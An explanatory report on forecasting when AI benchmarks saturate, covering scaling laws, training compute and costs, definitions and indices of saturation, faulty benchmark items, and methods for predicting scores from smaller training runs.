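# Forecasting when AI benchmarks saturate, and what such forecasts mean for investment in training

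## What are benchmarks, training compute and scaling laws?

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to its ceiling that the scores no longer distinguish them. Scores tend to rise with the amount of computation used in training, so researchers have tried to predict how much more computation and time it will take to saturate a given benchmark. These predictions matter to whoever pays for training, because a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the money is spent before the results are known.

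### Benchmarks

To test a model on three-digit addition, a tester asks for the sum of 248 and 617, accepts only 865, repeats this with a few hundred other pairs and reports the percentage of right answers. The chance level, which is the score from blind guessing, is practically zero because there are about 1,800 possible sums. It is much higher on multiple-choice tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used set of exam-style questions, offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses blindly scores about 25%.

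At the other end is the ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice. It often lies below 100%, because people write the questions and the answer keys and people make mistakes. If five keys in a hundred are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. (A model that scores 99% on such a test has probably seen the key.)

### Training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the function gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion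 parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Leading models now need far more. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent runs at around 10²⁶ operations, which would take everyone on Earth 400 million years at one operation a second each. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, 6.4 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4.5, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

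These training compute figures are estimates, since most developers don't publish their own. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between scores and compute in better-documented models. When it tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Forecasters have to watch for estimates derived from scores, because they can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores.

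### Loss and the power law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is 2.30; if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69; and if it was 1, the loss is zero. The model's overall loss is the average of these values over a long text.

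Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss follows a power law in compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute, divided well between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Such a formula is called a scaling law. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. Each further 11% cut therefore requires ten times as much compute. A developer who went from 1 unit of compute to 10 for the first cut must add 90 units for the next and 900 for the one after. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

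The formula cannot hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, fitted to the results of more than 400 models. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur, because a writer could always have chosen another word. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. More compute reduces these two terms but not E.

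The newer fit also overturned the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of readings taken partway through runs tuned for longer training, which made short runs look worse than they were. To test their own advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher.

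That is a seven-point gap with no difference in compute. Any forecast in FLOP therefore depends on an assumption about how well developers will use the compute, and their practice has changed since 2022. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers now deliberately train smaller models on much more text than that, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals of Chinchilla's fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats power laws of this sort as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between experimental settings, and that seems the right way to use them.

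### Why scores follow an S-curve

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. In the Gopher family, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the full model reached 60%.

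One explanation is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. The average can change smoothly even when one small part of it jumps, much as seasonal temperatures are steadier than daily weather.

The scoring rule can make the jump in scores more abrupt. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 20%, the whole answer is right 0.8% of the time. At 43% per digit, this rises to 8%, and at 93%, to 80%. The early improvement from 20% to 43% per digit barely raises the score because the rule gives no credit for getting two digits out of three right.

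The score flattens again near the ceiling because the remaining questions are the hardest or are faulty. It therefore follows an S-curve, rising slowly just above chance and fastest in the middle. The table below shows invented scores for a benchmark with a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, alongside a loss that starts at 3.00 and falls at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found.

| Training compute | Loss | Benchmark score |
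|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 27% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 93% |

Raising the benchmark score from 35% to 60% takes 90 extra units of compute, while raising it from 85% to 93% takes 9,000, a hundred times as much compute for about a third of the gain.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 model families, across five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, rose along a fairly smooth S-curve, but scores on individual tasks were much more erratic. Epoch AI also found it hard to predict far ahead from weak models alone. On the flat part at the bottom of the curve, a benchmark whose steep rise is one order of magnitude of compute away looks much like one whose rise is three away.

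### Three ways to buy a higher score

Everything so far concerns the first stage of training, usually called pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can also pay for post-training, which includes instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They can also let the finished model compute for longer when answering, for instance by having it write out its working before it replies. This does not change the model's parameters, but it adds to the cost of every answer.

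Producing a single answer takes far less computation than training a model. Ostrovsky gives about 100 trillion operations for an ordinary chatbot reply, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals roughly a trillion replies. But the amount varies a great deal. Free chatbots use little computation, while agents, which carry out longer jobs such as writing software, use much more.

The distinction became pressing in 2025. GPT-4.5, which used about three times the training compute of GPT-4, got a cool reception when it was released that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the release added to existing doubts about whether pre-training was still worth its cost. Meanwhile, OpenAI was getting strong results from "reasoning" models such as o1 and o3, which compute at length before answering. Epoch AI declines to infer these models' training compute from their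 benchmark scores, since the usual relation between the two may no longer hold. Anyone who includes reasoning models in a plot of scores against training compute alone will attribute to training the gains that came from the extra computation before answering.

### The price of a run and the price of a data centre

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. They assume that in pre-training a chip completes 15% to 35% of the operations it is capable of, and that it rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those figures and the chip they use, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, so even a perfect forecast of compute would leave the cost uncertain by a factor of more than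 four.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $490 million. Running 100,000 of these chips for a little over 100 days would provide that many hours.

This price covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers spend much more on the experiments leading up to it, on generating training data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. At two smaller Chinese companies, final runs took about 23% (MiniMax) and 12% (Z.ai) of this spending. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ widely in size and business, and final runs were a minority of the spending at all of them.

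Capital expenditure pays for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The third quarter's spending would pay for more than 400 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

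Adding the cost of a training run to the cost of the hardware would count part of the hardware twice, because the cost of a run already includes its share of the hardware. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the Grok 4 run in two ways, once from chip rental prices and once from electricity plus the share of the chips' working life that the run used, and got $490 million both times. The rest of the hardware's working life goes to other runs, experiments and serving customers, so a company can have good reason to build a data centre before deciding which model to train there.

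### The two forecasts

A saturation forecast can be stated as an amount of compute or a date. In 2023, Epoch AI forecast the compute needed to reach a human-level score of 80% on BIG-Bench, which is below the benchmark's ceiling. It expected models to reach that score at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶. Converting these figures to dates requires knowing how fast developers increase the compute used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. At that pace, the roughly eightfold increase from the first compute figure to the second would take about 16 months.

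The date a benchmark saturates depends on how fast training compute grows, as well as on how much compute saturation requires. If money or chips run short, compute grows more slowly and saturation comes later, even if the forecast of the compute required was exactly right. Better algorithms, better post-training or longer computation at answering time can bring saturation forward without a larger training run.

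## When does a benchmark count as saturated, and how long does that take?

Forecasters define saturation in several ways. Some call a benchmark saturated when a model matches human experts, and others when a score passes a fixed mark such as 80% or 90%. Still others wait until scores reach the highest level the test allows in practice, or until scores no longer distinguish the leading models. A benchmark can meet these conditions at quite different times and may never meet some of them.

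### Four definitions

Epoch AI's BIG-Bench forecast used a human-level score as the threshold for saturation. This definition is easy to explain, but it requires testing people on the same benchmark. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rejected it in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, their study of 60 language benchmarks, because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have all passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another.

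A fixed threshold is easier to check. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. By that rule, 27 of its benchmarks were saturated and 25 were not, and 23 of those 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. The choice of threshold matters because scores flatten near the top of the S-curve, so a forecast may put 90% at about ten times the compute needed for 80%. If the threshold is above the benchmark's ceiling, no model will legitimately reach it.

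The practical ceiling avoids that problem, but it is hard to estimate. Epoch AI tried in October 2025 with FrontierMath, its collection of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. It ran models on the problems many times and counted how many they had ever solved. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved, so the total appeared to be near its limit. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a corrected version of the main problem set. The 2025 estimate was well below the test's ceiling because it measured only what models at the time could solve.

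Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the ceiling and differ by no more than chance would produce. If the scores differ that little but are well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnant instead.

### Stagnation can end suddenly

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on it in autumn 2025. It solved one more of the 48 problems than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at the gap between these two models would have called the benchmark saturated, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

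This pattern predates chatbots. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Of the 1,079 score histories it sorted by shape, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped. The paper suggests that scores may level off because they have reached the ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. The curve looks much the same in all three cases. The paper's database held only about a third of the record-setting results, by its own estimate, so the proportions are rough.

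Some plateaus well below 100% may be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. That share is 100% for a formal proof but lower for a short story, because the right output depends partly on the reader's taste, which is not in the prompt. Majumdar found that on mathematics benchmarks where the top models score close together, they score near 100%, while on most writing benchmarks they cluster well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but today's models could also be worse at writing.

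### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn statistical separation into a number between 0 and 1. They start from the five best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions, with s₁ the highest and s₅ the fifth. Each score involves some luck, because the test has a finite number of items, n. The standard error estimates the size of that luck:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

With α = 1 this is the textbook formula for a proportion. Akhtar and colleagues set α = 0.5, which replaces n with its square root. They then combine the errors of the first and fifth scores, and divide the gap between those scores by the result:

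SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index, S, equals 1 if the top five models tie, 0.37 if the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 if the gap is two. Akhtar and colleagues call values under 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and anything above 0.9 very high.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth scores 90%.

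| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| SE_Δ | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| S | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Label | very high | low |

The models and the test are the same in both columns. Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the huge tests would hardly ever count as saturated. That reason is practical rather than statistical, since α = 0.5 treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had 32. When they varied α and the number of top models, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label between α = 0.5 and α = 1. The index therefore works for ranking benchmarks against each other, but it is a poor way to decide whether a benchmark was saturated on a given date.

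The "low" label in the right-hand column needs careful interpretation. The gap in that column is 1.56 standard errors, and a conventional 95% significance test requires 1.96, so the test would not distinguish the two models there either.

The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures how closely the top scores cluster, however high or low they are. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. By contrast, in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, but the five models with scores in the announcement range from 73.2% to 97.6%. On the 41 private problems, with α = 0.5, those scores give a low S of about 0.18, because the benchmark still clearly separates the best model from the fifth, even though the best model has almost no room left to improve on it.

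To predict when a score will pass 90%, a forecaster only has to predict the leading model's score, and scaling laws are at least relevant to that. Predicting a loss of separation means predicting the gap between the first and fifth models, which depends on how closely developers follow one another. A loss of separation can also reverse, because one much better model reopens the gap. For most purposes the threshold is better to forecast, provided it lies below the ceiling and the forecaster fixes the test version and testing conditions in advance.

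### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their benchmarks from the reports that large developers publish with new models, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports. They added others, such as tests in languages other than English, to fill gaps. All 60 are text-only. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin, known faults and top five scores.

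The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant when age was considered alone, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties. The small difference between young and old benchmarks suggests that newer ones saturate faster, since old benchmarks would be saturated far more often if all benchmarks lasted equally long. However, some of the young ones may only be stagnant.

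Larger tests were less saturated. This is to be expected because more items make small differences visible, but part of the result comes from how the index is defined. A larger n reduces the standard error, which raises R and lowers S even if the scores don't change.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. It is now a much weaker example, because five models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version in OpenAI's September 2026 results.

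Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, which goes against the common advice to keep test questions secret so that they don't leak into training data. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to rule out even a large benefit from secrecy, so the result is weak evidence against it.

Age also confounds several comparisons. The multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than the English-only ones, but they were also newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than those without, but they were also older, at 52 months compared with 31. Models may exploit the faults, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

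### Faulty tasks lower the ceiling

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

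If each of those 19 errors cost a correct solver the point, the original Tier 4 had a ceiling of about 62%, and a forecast that models would reach 90% on it could not have come true. The highest score on the old version in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* is GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have placed that score near the middle of the S-curve, but with a ceiling of 62% it was well past the middle.

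After the correction, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The faults had therefore done little harm to comparisons between models, but they had made any forecast of score levels much less reliable. Scores from before and after the correction also aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, but the scores alone don't show how much of the rise from 38% came from better models.

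In programming benchmarks, the fault usually lies in the automatic tests that judge the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some tests were too narrow, as Akhtar and colleagues describe, and others too wide. A narrow test may accept only one way of writing the solution, while a wide one may check for behaviour that isn't mentioned in the problem.

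Those 82 or so faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, which puts the practical ceiling at roughly 84%. A model can score higher, because a correct solution may happen to be the version that the tests accept. But a model that scores far above 84% was probably trained on the problems or the projects they come from.

### How long recent benchmarks have lasted

The table covers five well-known benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic subjects. ARC-AGI-2 has harder visual puzzles than ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules.

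| Benchmark | Released | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | about 81% (February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 65.0%, with tools (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, corrected version (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

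The September 2026 scores, except the 62.7%, come from OpenAI's announcement. The launch score for Tier 4 comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks. The SWE-bench Verified score dates from around the time of the audit, after which OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's September announcement does not include the benchmark.

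GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores, published on the same day but obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the test to the model and the model's moves back to the test. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (MindStudio, *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real-world use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats the standard result as the one to compare with other models.

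The 62.7% score is the better one for comparing developers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same basis. Someone who wants to know what a customer can get out of the model may prefer 99.9%. A forecast that a model would pass 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 was right only under the harness that produced the 99.9% score. The 37-point difference between the harnesses is larger than most differences between rival models, and none of it comes from training compute.

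### Are past lifespans a guide to new benchmarks?

Four of the five benchmarks reached 80% within about a year and a half of release. SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 reached it under ordinary conditions, though Tier 4 only after its correction, and ARC-AGI-3 reached it only with OpenAI's harness. The fifth, Humanity's Last Exam, had not reached 80% after 20 months. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, took about two and a half years to go from 39% to a level that Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls clearly saturated. A reasonable starting guess for a new benchmark of this kind is one to two years to reach 80%, with a real chance that it takes longer.

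The guess is probably somewhat too short, because the well-known cases are a biased sample. An average of completed lifespans leaves out benchmarks that haven't saturated yet. The 25 benchmarks below 80% in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* were mostly new, and nobody yet knows how long they will last. Many other benchmarks are never seriously attempted, so they can stay unsaturated forever. In the collection that Ott and colleagues studied, only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

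Designers have also begun making benchmarks harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. It cites Ofir Press, who created the original SWE-bench, for the idea of questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. But a launch score near zero does not guarantee that a benchmark will last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% at launch to 62.7% within six months.

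The lifespans of past benchmarks are least useful for predicting when a benchmark of unsolved problems will saturate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) asks models to settle 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. A computer program checks the proofs, so the scores don't depend on an answer key that might contain errors. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures (3%). The earlier benchmarks in this section all consisted of tasks that somebody could already do, so high scores were possible in principle. Some of these conjectures may be out of reach for decades, in which case both the highest achievable score and the date when models will reach it are unknown.

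## How can a developer predict a benchmark score from smaller training runs?

A developer planning a large training run can first train much smaller models on the same kind of data with the same methods, and record how their scores change with compute. The developer then fits a formula to the results and extends it to the compute of the large run to predict its score. The small runs cost a small fraction of what the large one does. Outsiders can't do this, because they see only finished models from many companies, all trained differently.

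Developers usually use a formula fitted to smaller training runs to predict the score of one planned model. A saturation forecast uses the same formula to calculate how much compute it would take to reach a score near the ceiling. Developers have published several tests of score predictions but hardly any of saturation forecasts, which are much harder.

### GPT-4's predicted scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two predictions made from smaller training runs. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behave the same way at small and large scale, then used small models to predict GPT-4's performance.

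OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and the final loss was very close to it.

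The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem, p, is the share of the model's attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−mean(ln p) = m / C^k

where m and k are constants. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the formula covers only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one it chose to plot, and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

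OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was impressive over a thousandfold gap in compute, but it is little help in predicting saturation. Whether a model gets close to 100% depends on the hardest problems, which OpenAI left out. The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the benchmark score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its score is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. OpenAI had therefore not forecast GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

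### Two-step prediction

Small models often do no better than chance on a hard benchmark, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. But the probability they assign to the right answer may already be rising as models grow. Two-step prediction therefore starts by predicting the loss on the right answers from training compute, or from model size and the amount of training text, and then converts that loss into a score.

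*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta's pilot runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, on models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each level of compute, Meta trained models of several sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. It fitted a straight line relating these best models' loss on the right answers to their compute, and an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, was slightly too low.

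The large run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest pilot run, but only the first step required extrapolating across that whole gap. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the pilots and so provided accuracy measurements at lower loss. A developer without an earlier generation of models would have had to extrapolate in both steps.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 pilot models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion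 tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models.

The first step uses the Chinchilla formula, with N parameters and D training tokens, except that L is now the loss on the right answers, per byte of text. The second step is an S-curve with four fitted constants:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

For MMLU, the fitted constants give

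L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

Accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the size term comes to 0.21 and the text term to 0.09, so the predicted loss is 0.75 and the predicted accuracy is about 52%. Its actual accuracy was about 49%. Bhagia and colleagues' prediction was only 0.6 points off because they used unrounded constants. Rounding the constants to two decimals moves the prediction by two or three points.

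The predictions were within about 2 points for both models on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The largest errors, 10 and 11 points, were on ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to tell in advance which predictions to distrust. Developers save copies of a model during training, and on some benchmarks the results jump around from one copy to the next. Across ten benchmarks, the size of these jumps in the largest pilot model's loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error. Results were stable and easy to predict on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, but unstable and hard to predict on OpenBookQA, which has only 500.

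Using less compute for the pilot models makes the prediction much worse. The full ladder of pilot models used 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute and had a relative error of 1.3% on MMLU. With only 0.1%, the error rose to about 12%. Adding larger pilot models reduced the error more than training small ones for longer.

All these results use an easier question format, in which the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. In the more usual format, the model sees all the options and has to name a letter. Models below several billion parameters do no better than chance at this, so the scores of the small models in the ladder can't be extrapolated. To predict MMLU scores in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use results from the large runs themselves. Their predictions came within half a point, but only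 after about half of the smaller target model's training and a quarter of the larger one's. A developer could still stop a run at that stage, but would already have paid for that part of the training.

The loss on the right answer also ignores the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability rose more. Bhagia and colleagues tried a measure that takes the wrong answers into account, but it raised the average error to between 5 and 6 points. The measure varied so little between models that small errors in the first step became large ones in the second.

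The MMLU formulas also can't produce a sensible saturation forecast. Formulas can predict the next model's score to within a point and still be useless near the ceiling. The second formula gives a score near 100% only if the loss is about zero, partly because Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point there with perfect accuracy to stabilise the fit. But the loss predicted by the first formula never falls below 0.45, however large the model, and the second formula converts that loss to a score of 77%. Together they imply that no amount of compute would bring a model to 80%, yet GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, though the testing format may have been different.

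### Direct prediction

The alternative is to predict the score from compute in one step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, proposed the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is the score corrected for guessing:

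Q = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

If each question has four options, random guessing gives a chance score of 25%, and a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50% after correcting for chance. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance score by training ten tiny models and averaging their results.

The formula produces an S-curve. When compute is small, −ln Q is large and the score is close to zero. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by the same number, 10^α, so the score approaches 100% without reaching it. When the score is near 100%, −ln Q is almost equal to the share of questions the model still gets wrong, so under the formula each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed proportion of the remaining mistakes.

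Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the constants on runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible formula, with a bend in the curve, had an average error of 2.5 points.

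To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replaced A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The average error was 1.8 points on a test set of the largest runs and those with the highest ratio of tokens to parameters.

Some researchers argue that predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, is less accurate than predicting the score directly because errors compound. A small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger error in the score, particularly where the S-curve relating the two is steep. In their comparison on the same models, the two-step methods missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, while the direct formula missed by 1.5. The two-step methods also fitted the pilot models slightly less well on average, so compounding may not explain the whole difference.

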